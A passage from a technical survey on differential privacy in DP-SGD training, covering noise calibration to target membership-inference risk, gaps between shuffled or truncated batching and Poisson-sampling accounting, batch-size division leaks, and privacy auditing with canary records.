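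Cherubin and colleagues also apply their method to attribute inference. They first show that without further assumptions no bound can be better than the one for membership, since changing the attribute might reverse the gradient. In practice, changing one field of a record often changes its gradient only a little. At each training step, their version of DP-SGD therefore computes the clipped gradient of every record in the batch for every possible value of the attribute, and records the largest distance R_t between two gradients of the same record with different values. The bound on the advantage becomes erf(q‖R‖/(2√2 σC)), where ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared R_t and C is the clipping norm.

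They trained classifiers on two datasets. One comes from the 1994 United States census, with age as the sensitive attribute, and the other records which products customers bought. The table gives the highest accuracy of an attacker choosing between two equally likely possibilities.

| Dataset | Membership inference | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 56% | 53% |
| Purchases | 57% | 51% |

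The difference is large for the purchase data, where one product out of 600 barely affects the gradient. The extra gradients slow training, particularly for attributes with many possible values, such as age, but an approximation reduces the computation about tenfold.

Unlike every other bound in this section, this one depends on the training data, so publishing it can leak information. If one unusual record produces the largest distance at some step, the bound may reveal that the record was in the dataset. Cherubin and colleagues note that the bound doesn't reveal the attribute, because the calculation covers all its possible values, whichever one is true. They recommend keeping the bound private whenever membership is also sensitive.

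## Choosing the noise to meet a target advantage

An accountant computes the attack risk for a given σ, but a developer usually needs the reverse. The dataset, batch size and computing budget fix q and T, and the developer looks for the smallest σ that keeps the risk within an acceptable limit, because more noise reduces accuracy. Researchers call this search calibration.

### The usual route through ε

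Most developers fix δ somewhat below one over the number of records and pick an ε, commonly between 2 and 10 in machine learning. They then run an accountant at trial values of σ until the computed ε matches the target. Training libraries automate this kind of search. For example, JAX Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.calibrate* includes a function that searches for the number of updates that a target ε allows.

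van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Bringing Differential Private SGD to Practice*, wanted to plan a run without an accountant and derived a formula, σ = √(2(ε + ln(1/δ))/ε), for ε below 0.5 and enough steps. It does not depend on T, which makes planning easy, but it can ask for far too much noise. At ε = 0.2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it gives σ = 10.8, about six times what the run in the example below needs.

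A developer who starts from a target attack advantage η can convert it to an ε with the bound η ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). At δ = 10⁻⁵, a target of η = 0.1 requires ε ≈ 0.2, and the accountant then computes σ for that (ε, δ) pair. For DP-SGD, this σ is large enough to meet the target but larger than necessary.

### Searching on the risk itself

Kulynych and colleagues skip ε and put the attack risk directly into the search. For advantage, the problem is to minimise σ subject to Pr[Y > 0] − Pr[X > 0] ≤ η\*, where X and Y are the total privacy losses without and with the record and η\* is the target. A binary search solves it:

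1. Start with a low σ that misses the target and a high σ that meets it.
2. Compute the advantage at the midpoint.
3. If it exceeds η\*, the midpoint becomes the new low end. Otherwise it becomes the new high end.
4. Stop when the interval is short enough, and return the high end, which meets the target.

The search works because raising σ never raises the risk, since an adversary could add the extra noise to the outputs. Sixteen halvings shrink an interval of length 50 to less than 0.001, and the calibration takes about a minute for 10,000 steps on an ordinary desktop. A developer with an older accountant can calibrate the noise by searching for the σ at which δ(0) = η\*.

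### A worked example

This example uses q = 0.001, T = 10,000 and a target advantage of η = 0.1, which caps attack accuracy at 55% when the prior odds are even. The figures here come from the Gaussian approximation, so they are estimates, not guarantees.

Inverting η = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1 gives μ = 2Φ⁻¹(0.55) ≈ 0.25. Solving the limit formula for σ gives

σ = 1/√(ln(1 + μ²/(q²T))) = 1/√(ln 7.32) ≈ 0.71.

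The usual method sets the noise to meet ε ≈ 0.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That requires μ ≈ 0.062, and therefore σ ≈ 1.8, about 2.5 times as much noise. The advantage at that σ is about 2.5%, a quarter of what the developer was willing to accept.

Nearly all of the waste comes from fixing δ in advance. Many (ε, δ) pairs imply η ≤ 0.1, and they need very different amounts of noise:

| δ | ε that implies η ≤ 0.1 | μ | σ |
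|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.201 | 0.062 | 1.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.101 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.182 | 0.155 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.227 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.251 | 0.71 |

The last row sets the noise directly from the target advantage. Its δ is the value of the privacy profile at ε = 0, though it may look alarming to readers used to treating δ as the chance of total failure.

A developer can also get a guarantee without an accountant. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, study runs that use each record once per epoch, at a random step. They bound the advantage by half the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which multiplies conveniently over epochs. The same argument works for Poisson batches and gives

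η ≤ ½√((1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))^T − 1).

In the example this certifies σ = 0.79, about 12% above the Gaussian estimate and less than half of what the usual route demands.

### How much noise and accuracy the direct route saves

Kulynych and colleagues compared the two routes using the example's q, T and δ, for targets from η = 0.01 to 0.25, and found that direct calibration needed up to 3.5 times less noise. Under the Gaussian approximation, the reduction is largest for strict targets, with a factor of about 3.3 at η = 0.01, 2.5 at 0.1 and 1.8 at 0.25.

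They also calibrated to a maximum true positive rate, between 10% and 50%, at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The savings were smaller but still significant. The plain Gaussian mechanism shows their rough size, because the σ it needs has a closed form, σ = 1/(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)). Capping the true positive rate at 10% for a false positive rate of 1% requires σ = 0.96 when calibrated directly and σ = 1.76 when calibrated through ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

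To measure the effect on accuracy, the team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset). They trained for three epochs on 67,348 sentences with q ≈ 0.004, at five noise levels from σ = 0.57 to 0.75. For each model, they computed the highest true positive rate an attack could reach, once from the (ε, δ) pair and once from the full trade-off function. At the same stated risk, using the trade-off function allowed a model up to 18.3 percentage points more accurate.

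In a 2025 paper that extends the method to attribute inference and reconstruction, Kulynych and colleagues report that 20% less noise raised accuracy on a text classification task from 52% to 70%. This result is a poor guide to the typical gain because it comes from one random seed and 872 test sentences. Also, an accuracy of 52% is barely better than guessing if the task has two balanced classes, so the comparison was probably made at a noise level where a small reduction decides whether the model learns anything.

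Ertan and van Dijk measured the effect of a similar change in noise on models that had already learned their tasks. At η = 0.1, their closed formula gives 15% to 25% more noise than an exact calculation. Using the exact value raised mean accuracy by 1.58 points on SST-2 with RoBERTa-base, a different language model, and by 0.43 to 2.38 points across all four of their models, with three seeds each. Accuracy improved in all 24 combinations of model and training length. It seems safer to expect a gain of a point or two from a saving of this size, though switching from the usual route to the direct one can save far more noise than 25%.

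A 10% advantage is also a strict target by the standards of the field. In their runs, the exact σ gave an ε between 0.94 and 1.02 at δ = 10⁻⁵, well below the usual range of 2 to 10. A developer who accepts ε = 8 is accepting an advantage above 50%.

### What a target on advantage leaves open

Kulynych and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to calibrating to η. Reducing the noise shifts the whole trade-off function, which also weakens protection at the low false positive rates that matter for confident attacks.

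They construct a mechanism to prove how bad this can get. Suppose the target is η = 0.5. The usual route then sets e^ε ≈ 3, so an attack with a 10% false positive rate finds at most 30% of present records. The direct route only requires η ≤ 0.5. A mechanism that reveals with probability 1/2 whether the record is present, and otherwise reveals nothing, meets this requirement. An attacker who accepts 10% false positives then finds 60% of present records, and one who accepts none still finds 50%.

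In this construction, calibration can replace one kind of mechanism with another, whereas in DP-SGD it changes only σ. Kulynych and colleagues note that the increase is less drastic for a Gaussian mechanism. Calibrated directly to η = 0.5, it permits a true positive rate of 53% at 10% false positives, 23 points above the 30% that the (ε, δ) pair guarantees. But the Gaussian mechanism produced by the usual route permits only 16%, well below its guaranteed 30%, so the real loss of protection is 37 points. Whether that loss matters depends on whether the developer wanted η = 0.5 or was relying on the extra protection.

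In the worked example, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% rises only mildly, from about 1.2% at σ = 1.8 to 1.9% at σ = 0.71. The gap widens at lower false positive rates, where the Gaussian figures are too optimistic for a σ as small as 0.71.

DP-SGD can come close to the constructed worst case if training uses only a small part of the data. With q = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, a record has a 9.5% chance of ever entering a batch, so η is at most 0.095 regardless of the noise. A search for η ≤ 0.1 would therefore return the smallest σ in its range. At σ = 0.1, an adversary who answers "present" whenever some step's output exceeds 0.7 correctly identifies 9.5% of present records and wrongly flags about one in a billion absent records.

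### Constraining a point on the curve

As a remedy, Kulynych and colleagues recommend choosing a low false positive rate α\* and requiring f(α\*) ≥ β\*. Because f never increases, the true positive rate stays at or below 1 − β\* at every false positive rate up to α\*. The binary search is the same, with f(α\*) in place of the advantage.

A target of this kind can also express a limit on precision, the share of positive answers that are correct. With even prior odds, a precision of at most p at false positive rate α corresponds to β = 1 − αp/(1 − p). For 80% at α = 1%, the true positive rate may be at most 4%. (The paper's table of such conversions has misprints. Its formula for accuracy gives a negative β.)

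riskcal, the software library that implements these methods, supports both kinds of target. Its documentation uses the example of at most 5% true positives at 1% false positives, and warns that the code is a research prototype to avoid, or to use with extra care, in production.

A target at one point doesn't determine the rest of the trade-off curve. Randomised response with ε = log 5 exactly meets a target of 5% true positive rate at 1% false positive rate, but its advantage is 0.67. For DP-SGD with a nearly Gaussian curve, the same target corresponds to μ ≈ 0.68 and an advantage of about 0.27, so this target is much looser than η = 0.1. A developer who wants to limit both the advantage and the true positive rate at low false positive rates can find the σ that meets each target and use the larger one.

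### Catastrophic failure

A point constraint also admits mechanisms that sometimes fail completely. The clinic that publishes a patient's record with some probability would meet the 5%-at-1% target at a probability of 4%, since f(0.01) = 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.950, but one patient in 25 would have their record published. For mechanisms like this, with f(0) < 1, Kulynych and colleagues advise going back to (ε, δ) with δ far below one over the number of records, because a tiny δ directly limits the chance of such a failure. Reporting μ doesn't work either, because no finite μ is valid for these mechanisms.

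DP-SGD has f(0) = 1 for any σ above zero. Gaussian noise can produce every output whether or not the record is present, so a test that never makes a false positive can never conclude that the record is present. In practice the computed f(0) is about 10⁻¹⁰ below 1, because the accountant cuts off the tails of the privacy loss distribution.

A trade-off function with f(0) = 1 can still fall sharply at very small α. In the run with q = 0.0001 and σ = 0.1, f(0) = 1, but f is already down to about 0.905 at a false positive rate of one in a billion. A developer who calibrates to η should therefore also check the curve at very low α, particularly when training passes over the data less than once or σ is well below 1.

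### Who sets the target

With this method, someone still has to choose an acceptable attack risk, but that is easier to discuss than ε. Kulynych and colleagues leave the choice open and ask, for instance, whether the 5% significance level common in the sciences is compatible with data-protection law. There is little reason to think so, since that convention was never meant to limit how many people an attacker may correctly identify. Gomez and colleagues expect regulators to set the budget and suggest stating it as μ, from which anyone can derive the risk they care about.

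*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives a way to convert existing recommendations, which mostly concern ε with δ = 0, into values of μ. It matches the two parameters by the ratio of true to false positive rates, because the difference between the rates is not very informative when both are tiny. At μ = 0.25, the value in the worked example, this ratio is at most 1.9 at a false positive rate of 1% and 3.0 at 0.001%. The paper recommends μ = ε/5 as a cautious rule, and μ = ε/3 if low-probability events can be ignored. Under the cautious rule, a policy that accepts ε = 1 would translate to μ = 0.2, which in the example gives σ ≈ 0.79 and an advantage of 8%.

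Ganev and colleagues apply the approach beyond model training, to generate synthetic data, artificial records that imitate a real table. Their generator, AIM-GDP, repeatedly picks the statistics it reproduces worst and measures them with Gaussian noise, deciding how to divide the privacy budget as it goes. Because its guarantee is a single μ fixed in advance, a data holder can use the Gaussian formulas to compute the budget from a target risk, without searching over σ.

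## Training code that departs from the Poisson-sampling analysis

Calibration gives a developer the right σ only if the training code draws its batches the way the accountant assumes. Nearly every accountant for DP-SGD assumes Poisson subsampling, but most training code instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, caps the batch size, or divides the noisy sum by a number that depends on the data. These departures remove anywhere from almost none to most of the protection that the stated ε implies.

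### Why most code shuffles

Poisson sampling suits the privacy analysis, but its batches vary in size, which makes it hard to run efficiently on modern hardware. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles. JAX, Google's numerical library, recompiles the program whenever the shape of its input changes, and Google's TPU chips accept only fixed shapes. A batch spread over many processors needs a size that divides evenly among them. Poisson sampling also requires reading records in random order, which is slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory.

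Instead of Poisson sampling, ordinary training code permutes the dataset once per epoch and cuts it into M batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues did this in 2016 and assumed Poisson sampling only "for ease of analysis". Most later implementations did the same. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), state-of-the-art code often shuffles while its developers report guarantees as though it used Poisson sampling. Opacus supports Poisson sampling, and TensorFlow Privacy includes a reminder that the ε it prints assumes Poisson sampling.

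### How much privacy shuffling loses

Comparing the two schemes requires a common neighbouring relation. Add/remove doesn't work for shuffling, because after a record is deleted the dataset no longer divides into M equal batches. Chua and colleagues therefore use the zero-out relation, which replaces the target with a blank record whose gradient is zero. For Poisson batches this is equivalent to add/remove.

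For one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶ and σ = 0.5, Poisson sampling gives ε below 1.96, shuffling gives ε above 10.994, and going through the data in a fixed, publicly known order gives 10.997. Shuffling therefore adds almost no privacy over a fixed order at this noise level. With σ = 1.3, Poisson sampling gives ε below 0.031 and shuffling gives ε above 0.26. Shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, which gives ε of about 3.6 at σ = 1.3, so the true ε for shuffling lies between 0.26 and 3.6.

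Shuffling does so badly because the other records can reveal which batch holds the target. Suppose each of them contributes −1 along the direction of the target's gradient, in units of the clipping norm, and a batch holds b records. A batch without the target sums to −b. The batch with the target sums to −b + 2, because the target contributes +1 where another record would contribute −1, and a batch with the blank record sums to −b + 1. Under either hypothesis one batch differs from the rest, and the adversary only has to judge whether it differs by 2 or by 1.

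At σ = 0.5, an output that is e¹¹ times as likely with the example present as with it absent lies 4.25 above the usual level, or 8.5 standard deviations. Noise alone reaches that height in any of 10,000 batches in only about one run in ten trillion. An adversary who sees such an output therefore knows which batch contained the example, and keeping the permutation secret gives no protection.

The rest of the trade-off curve is also worse than under Poisson sampling. In this example, a test that answers "present" when some batch lies more than 5 standard deviations above the usual level finds 16% of present records at a false positive rate of 0.42%, where the Poisson guarantee allows at most 3%. With a threshold of 4.15, the test finds 53% of present records at a false positive rate of 17%, an advantage of 0.36. Under Poisson sampling with the same q, σ and number of steps, the closed formula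 based on the chi-squared divergence caps the advantage at 0.037.

Chua and colleagues prove that at large enough ε, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling, because a shuffled record enters exactly one batch per epoch and a Poisson record may enter several. The Poisson figure is therefore cautious at those values of ε, but it is too optimistic at the values of ε and δ that people report.

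These results cover a single epoch. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) derived lower bounds for shuffling over several epochs and again found substantial gaps. They also showed that massively parallel computation makes Poisson sampling practical for large datasets, which removes much of the reason for not using it.

### Random allocation

Shuffling makes the records' batch assignments dependent, because a batch of fixed size that gains one record must lose another. Random allocation removes this dependence by assigning each record independently to one of the M batches in an epoch, with equal probability. Batch sizes then vary, but every record is still used exactly once per epoch. Under Poisson sampling with q = 1/M, about 37% of records miss the epoch entirely and 26% enter more than one batch.

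With independent choices, the worst case again reduces to one number per step. van Dijk and Ertan take this reduction from Feldman and Shenfeld, who proved it in 2025. The adversary sees M numbers:

- under H0, all of them follow N(0, σ²);
- under H1, one of them, at a uniformly random position, follows N(1, σ²), and the rest follow N(0, σ²).

The likelihood ratio is the average over the M steps of exp((2yⱼ − 1)/(2σ²)), so a single large output contributes about 1/M as much as it would if the adversary knew the example's position. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 steps, a rough calculation gives ε ≈ 1.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶, close to the Poisson figure and far below the 11 for shuffling.

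As in the Poisson derivation, each term has variance e^(1/σ²) − 1 under H0, so the average has a standard deviation of about √((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M). When M is large and this standard deviation is small, the privacy loss is nearly normal. van Dijk and Ertan accordingly find that one epoch approaches a Gaussian curve with

μ = √((e^(1/σ²) − 1)/(M − 1)).

μ grows by a factor of √E over E epochs with a fresh allocation each epoch. The Poisson formula gives the same limit at q = 1/M.

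Their bound for a finite number of steps is very loose. To guarantee an advantage of at most 0.01 in one epoch at σ = 1, the theorem requires M ≈ 1.14 million steps. A more exact treatment of one moment lowers this to 430,000. The bound is the sum of a leading term, μ/√(2π), and an error term from the Berry–Esseen theorem, and the error term accounts for nearly all of it. Setting the leading term alone equal to 0.01 gives μ = 0.025 and M ≈ 2,700. In their numerical checks at large M, the leading term matched the exact advantage to within 0.02%. At M = 2,700, correcting for the skewness and heavy tails of the likelihood ratio changes the leading term by only about 0.1%.

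The difference matters because they base practical advice on the larger number. To keep the noise in the average gradient below a tenth of the clipping norm, they ask for ten records per step, so 1.14 million steps require a dataset of 11.4 million records. With 2,700 steps, 27,000 records would be enough. They also conclude that training should be limited to about one epoch, since 100 epochs would need about ten billion steps under their finite bound. That bound adds up the advantages of the epochs, while the Gaussian limit grows only with √E and gives about 270,000 steps. Feldman and Shenfeld have since published a numerical accountant for random allocation, which can be used to check any particular case without either approximation.

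### A floor under the noise

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, approach the question from the other side and ask how little noise could ever be enough. They measure the greatest distance between the trade-off curve and the diagonal, which is η/√2. Written in terms of η, their theorem for one shuffled epoch of M batches is that at least one of these must hold:

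- σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M);
- η ≥ ½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With M = 10,000, either σ is at least 0.23 or the advantage is at least 0.45.

The proof uses a simple test for whether the target record is present. After every output is divided by σ, the noise has standard deviation 1 and the output of the target's batch is shifted up by 1/σ. The test answers "present" if the largest of the M outputs exceeds 1/σ. If the record is present, this happens at least half the time, because the output of its batch is as likely to land above its mean as below. If the record is absent, it happens only when one of M pure noise draws exceeds 1/σ, and the largest of M standard normal draws rarely exceeds √(2 ln M). At M = 10,000 and σ = 0.233, the threshold is 4.29, and the test answers "present" for 8.5% of absent records and 54% of present ones.

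This argument uses only the pair of distributions from random allocation, so the floor also applies to random allocation. Under Poisson sampling, the record is absent from the whole epoch with probability about 1/e, which multiplies the lower bound on η by 0.63 and leaves the threshold for σ unchanged.

The theorem is sound, but Ertan and van Dijk read a great deal into it. They describe the floor as a bottleneck that prevents DP-SGD from being both private and accurate, and they point out that even a dataset of 5.8 billion images with batches of 256 would still need σ ≈ 0.17. Developers already use far more noise than that:

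| Training run | Batches per epoch (1/q) | Floor for σ | σ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | about 25,000 | 0.22 | 0.614 |
| Digit classifier of Bu and colleagues | 234 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuning of Kulynych and colleagues | about 250 | 0.30 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 run analysed by Gomez and colleagues | 3 | 0.67 | 9.4 |

These developers all chose σ to meet a privacy target, not because of the floor, and any reasonable target requires noise well above the floor. Noise at the floor guarantees little privacy. When Ertan and van Dijk ran accountants at the floor for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, ε was at least 19.5 after one shuffled epoch and at least 103.7 after ten.

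Their accuracy experiments overstate how much the floor hurts accuracy. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs with batches of 128 fell from 80.1% to 40.4% when they added noise at the floor, σ = 0.29. With batches of 512 the floor rises to 0.33, but the noise in the average gradient, which is what hurts accuracy, falls by more than two thirds, and the accuracy loss shrinks from 40 points to 11. The CIFAR-10 run in the table uses 32 times as much noise as their σ = 0.29 run, but its batches of about 16,500 images leave a quarter as much noise in the average gradient. They also tuned the optimiser without noise and kept those settings for the noisy runs, which probably widened the gap. Contrary to their reading, a larger dataset does help, because it allows larger batches at the same M and σ.

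The theorem is more useful as a warning about how sharply privacy worsens at low noise. At M = 10,000 under random allocation, the advantage is at least 0.45 at σ = 0.23 and at most 0.04 at σ = 0.5. Real shuffling needs more noise than the floor. In the example where the other records reveal the target's batch, the adversary's advantage is still 0.36 even though σ = 0.5 is more than twice the floor.

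### Batches with a maximum size

Code that does sample randomly usually has to fit each batch into a fixed number of slots, so it pads small batches with blank records and drops records from large ones. Padding is harmless because blank records add nothing to the gradient sum. But when records are dropped, the full batch acts like a batch of fixed size, in which one record can change the sum by up to two clipped gradients instead of one.

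Chua and colleagues first accounted for capping the size of Poisson batches in *Scalable DP-SGD*, by treating any overflow as a failure. If Poisson sampling is (ε, δ)-private and the probability that any batch in the run overflows is p, the truncated version is (ε, δ + e^ε p)-private, so p must be tiny. With a million records and q = 0.01, batches average 10,000 records with a standard deviation of about 100. Keeping the chance of any overflow in 10,000 steps below 10⁻⁷ requires a cap of about 10,700, so around 7% of the slots hold padding.

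Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, charges for the doubled change only on the steps where it can happen. His dominating pair first draws whether the other records fill the batch:

- If they leave room, the step is the ordinary subsampled Gaussian mechanism, with a shift of 1 and sampling rate q.
- If they fill it, the shift is 2, and the sampling rate is slightly below q because random truncation may drop the target.

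The adversary learns which case occurred. The probability of each case doesn't depend on the target, so the accountant can take a weighted average of the two privacy loss distributions and compose as usual. In the example, a cap of 10,300 overflows on about one step in 700 and reduces the padding to about 3%. At σ = 1, this cap raises μ by roughly 2% or less, although the effect is larger in the tail.

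Ganesh's result reduces to plain Poisson sampling when no batch overflows, and gives the known doubled shift of fixed-size batches when every batch does. The overflow probability depends on the number of records, so under add/remove the guarantee applies to a dataset of a stated size. Ganesh advises against combining it with other mechanisms in that case. Under zero-out, this limitation does not arise because both datasets have the same size.

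The dummy records that Feldman and colleagues add to hide batch sizes also solve the truncation problem. The adversary sees only the total count of real and dummy records. For a given total, a batch without the target record has an extra dummy in its place. The two batches therefore differ in at most one entry, even after random truncation, so the sum changes by at most one clipped gradient. In their experiments, the privacy loss was smaller than under Ganesh's analysis of plain truncation when both methods filled the same share of each batch with real records. The method also works with random allocation, which previously had no truncation analysis.

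### How VaultGemma drew its batches

Google's team used truncated Poisson sampling for *VaultGemma*. The original method prepares all the batches in advance with a large distributed job. The team instead drew them inside the data loader during training and found no significant slowdown. Padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

So little padding was enough because the batches were so large. The batch size has a mean of 517,989 sequences and a standard deviation of about 720, or 0.14% of the mean. A cap 2% above the mean is about 14 standard deviations away, so overflow practically never happens. The team also split each batch into 64 parts and added a share of the noise to each. This departs from the textbook algorithm but doesn't affect privacy, because the sum of independent Gaussian noises is a Gaussian whose variance is the sum of theirs.

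They used a loss-distribution accountant under the zero-out relation. Taken alone, the resulting ε ≤ 2 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ implies only that the adversarial advantage is at most 0.76. The training mixture contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens if all of it was packed. That gives q ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵, about four passes over the data, and μ ≈ 0.05 from the limit formula, so the advantage would be about 2%. The tail is much heavier than this μ suggests, since a Gaussian curve with μ = 0.05 would have ε ≈ 0.3 at the same δ, compared with the reported bound of 2.

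The guarantee covers one sequence after sampling and packing, not one document or person. Packing may put several documents into one sequence or split one document across many. The mixture may include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. The guarantee treats these copies as separate records. For a sequence that appears seven times, the standard group-privacy bound weakens the guarantee to ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

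### Dividing by the batch size

Training code usually divides the noisy sum by a batch size before updating the weights. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this division can leak information and that the standard analysis wrongly ignores it. Lebeda and colleagues raised the same concern earlier but did not analyse it.

The argument applies to code that calculates the expected batch size qN from the actual dataset and divides the noisy gradient sum by it. Under add/remove, N differs by one between neighbours, so the divisor is qN for one and q(N + 1) for the other. The noise in the released update is then slightly smaller for the larger dataset, by a factor of N/(N + 1), in each of its n coordinates. One coordinate gives almost no information about such a small difference, but a model has millions of coordinates, and an adversary can estimate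 the noise level from all of them together.

The size of the leak follows from how precisely n normal draws determine their standard deviation. If every gradient is zero, which differential privacy has to allow for, the update is pure noise and telling the two datasets apart is a test with

μ ≈ √(2n)/N

per step. Wang and colleagues prove an actual violation only for q = 1 and call the other cases potential violations, but with zero gradients the draw of the batch doesn't matter and the leak is real at any q. Raising σ doesn't help, because the ratio of the two noise levels stays the same.

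They audited four published training methods to see whether the leak shows up in code. Each audit used neighbouring datasets of 4 and 5 images, σ = 10 and 10,000 trials of a single step, on models with 20,000 to more than a million parameters. All four methods leaked more than the standard analysis allows. This was expected because, with so few records, the noise level changes by a fifth between the two datasets, which is easy to detect from 20,000 coordinates. For three of the methods, they ran a version of Opacus that matched the update rule in the published paper rather than the version the released code used. Their audit is too slow for large datasets, so it doesn't show how much a realistic run leaks.

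For 60,000 training images and a model of 1.49 million parameters, the formula gives a μ of about 0.029 per step and 0.41 after 200 steps, which corresponds to an advantage of 16%. With q = 0.005 and σ = 10, the gradients themselves would contribute a μ of only 0.007 over the same 200 steps. For a model and dataset of VaultGemma's size, the leak from the division would be about 0.001 over the whole run, compared with 0.05 from the gradients.

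The reply to Wang and colleagues is that dividing by a public constant is post-processing, a calculation on the output that can't weaken the guarantee. van Dijk and Ertan make this point about the expected batch size, and Chua and colleagues note that the constant can simply be absorbed into the learning rate. Wang and colleagues accept it in an appendix for the case where both datasets lead to the same divisor. The two sides therefore disagree less about mathematics than about whether the divisor is the same for both datasets, which depends on the code and on the neighbouring relation:

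| Divisor | Neighbouring relation | Does the standard guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a constant fixed in advance | Any | Yes |
| qN, computed from the dataset | Zero-out or replace-one | Yes, since N is the same for both |
| qN, computed from the dataset | Add/remove | No, the division adds μ ≈ √(2n)/N per step |
| Number of records actually drawn | Any | No, the division can reveal the batch size |

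The practice in the third row leaks the size of the dataset. This is harmless if the developer publishes the exact size anyway and the guarantee treats it as public, as zero-out does. Under add/remove, the guarantee also has to protect the size.

The last row is the most serious. For a model with n parameters, the adversary can estimate the number of records drawn with an error of about that number divided by √(2n). With a batch of 256 and 26,000 parameters, the error is about one record, and with a million parameters the adversary can recover the exact number. The division has much the same effect as publishing the batch size, which must stay secret for amplification to hold.

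Opacus's default divisor was the number of records drawn in versions 0.12 and 0.13, qN in versions 0.14 and 0.15, and qN rounded down to a whole number in versions 1.0 to 1.5.4. Rounding removes the leak for most dataset sizes, because adding one record usually leaves the rounded number unchanged. When the number does change, it changes by 1, which is a much larger relative change than 1/N. An earlier audit by Cebere and co-workers found an ε of about 2.5 where the built-in accountant gave 1.2, but only for small datasets.

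Wang and colleagues show that large datasets are also vulnerable. With q = 0.005, going from 140,199 records to 140,200 raises the divisor from 700 to 701. For a model with 26,010 parameters, this gives μ ≈ 0.33 per step and about 4.6 after 200 steps, enough for an adversary to guess correctly about 99% of the time. At this sampling rate, the problem affects one dataset size in 200, but a privacy guarantee must hold for all of them.

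A developer can avoid all these problems by choosing the divisor before training and hard-coding it. The sampling rate needs to be hard-coded too, because code that sets q to the batch size divided by N also behaves differently on the two datasets. In Opacus 1.5.4, setting the loss reduction to "sum" instead of "mean" removes the division, and the developer can lower the learning rate to compensate.

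## What attacks achieve compared with the bounds

A privacy accountant computes an upper bound on what any adversary can learn from a training run, provided that the code matches the analysis. A privacy audit estimates a lower bound on leakage by attacking the training code and working out how much leakage the attack's success rate requires. A result above the stated guarantee means that the code or the analysis is wrong, as happened with Opacus on small datasets. If the result is below the guarantee, either training leaks less than the guarantee allows or a better attack would have found more.

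### From error counts to a lower bound

The auditor starts with a dataset and a canary, a record that should be easy to detect, such as a blank or mislabelled image. They train many models with the canary and many without it, then score each model, usually by its loss on the canary. Training on the canary tends to lower this loss, so the auditor guesses that the canary was present when the loss falls below a threshold. They count the wrong guesses to get the observed false positive and false negative rates.

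Luck can make these rates look too good. The auditor therefore replaces each one with the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a confidence interval for counts of independent trials. If the upper ends are α̂ and β̂, then with the chosen confidence f(α̂) ≤ β̂. Putting this into the formula that links f to δ(ε) gives

ε ≥ log((1 − β̂ − δ) / α̂).

Modi and colleagues point out that the largest ε an audit can detect grows only logarithmically with the number of models. If an auditor trains 200 models on each of two neighbouring datasets and the attack makes no mistakes, the 95% upper confidence limits on its false positive and false negative rates are both 1.8%, which proves only ε ≥ 4.0. Proving ε ≥ 8 would take about 11,000 models per dataset, also with no mistakes.

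No attack on a typical mechanism with ε = 8 is that accurate. The Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.67, and its trade-off function touches the line for ε = 8 at a false positive rate of about one in 100 million. At that rate, the best test detects only 4 in 100,000 of the records that are present. An auditor who relied on this line would need hundreds of millions of models.

### Fitting the curve instead of one line

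The middle of a trade-off function is much easier to measure than its tail. Against the mechanism with μ = 1.67, the best test with equal error rates is wrong 20% of the time, so 200 models of each kind would typically produce 40 mistakes on each side. Both upper ends are then about 26%. The formula for a single (ε, δ) pair turns this into ε ≥ 1.04. If the auditor assumes that the curve is Gaussian, the same numbers give

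μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α̂) − Φ⁻¹(β̂) = 1.27,

which corresponds to ε ≥ 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The improvement comes from the assumed shape, which lets the auditor infer the rare outputs from the common ones.

For DP-SGD the Gaussian shape is only an approximation, and Modi and colleagues treat this extrapolation as a heuristic. An auditor can check a claim without it by comparing the measured point with the curve that an accountant computes for the claimed q, σ and T. Suppose a developer claims μ = 1, or ε = 4.38, for the mechanism that really has μ = 1.67. Under the claimed curve, a false positive rate of 26% implies a false negative rate of at least 36%. The audit achieved 26%, so the claim is false. An auditor who checked only the pair ε = 4.38 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would find nothing wrong, because that pair allows both error rates to be as low as 1.2%.

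A second common shortcut is to try many thresholds on the same models and report the best result, which tends to be too high because the results are noisy. The valid approach is to choose the threshold on one set of models and measure the errors on another, or to widen the confidence intervals to allow for the number of thresholds. Modi and colleagues quote Nasr and co-workers, who acknowledged in their 2023 audit that the shortcut is "technically not valid".

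To see how much the shortcuts matter, Modi and colleagues trained a digit classifier 400 times at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵, half of the time with a blank image as the canary. They then analysed the same models in several ways:

| Models used to choose the threshold | Conversion | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| The same models | Gaussian curve | 3.71 |
| A separate half | Gaussian curve | 1.58 |
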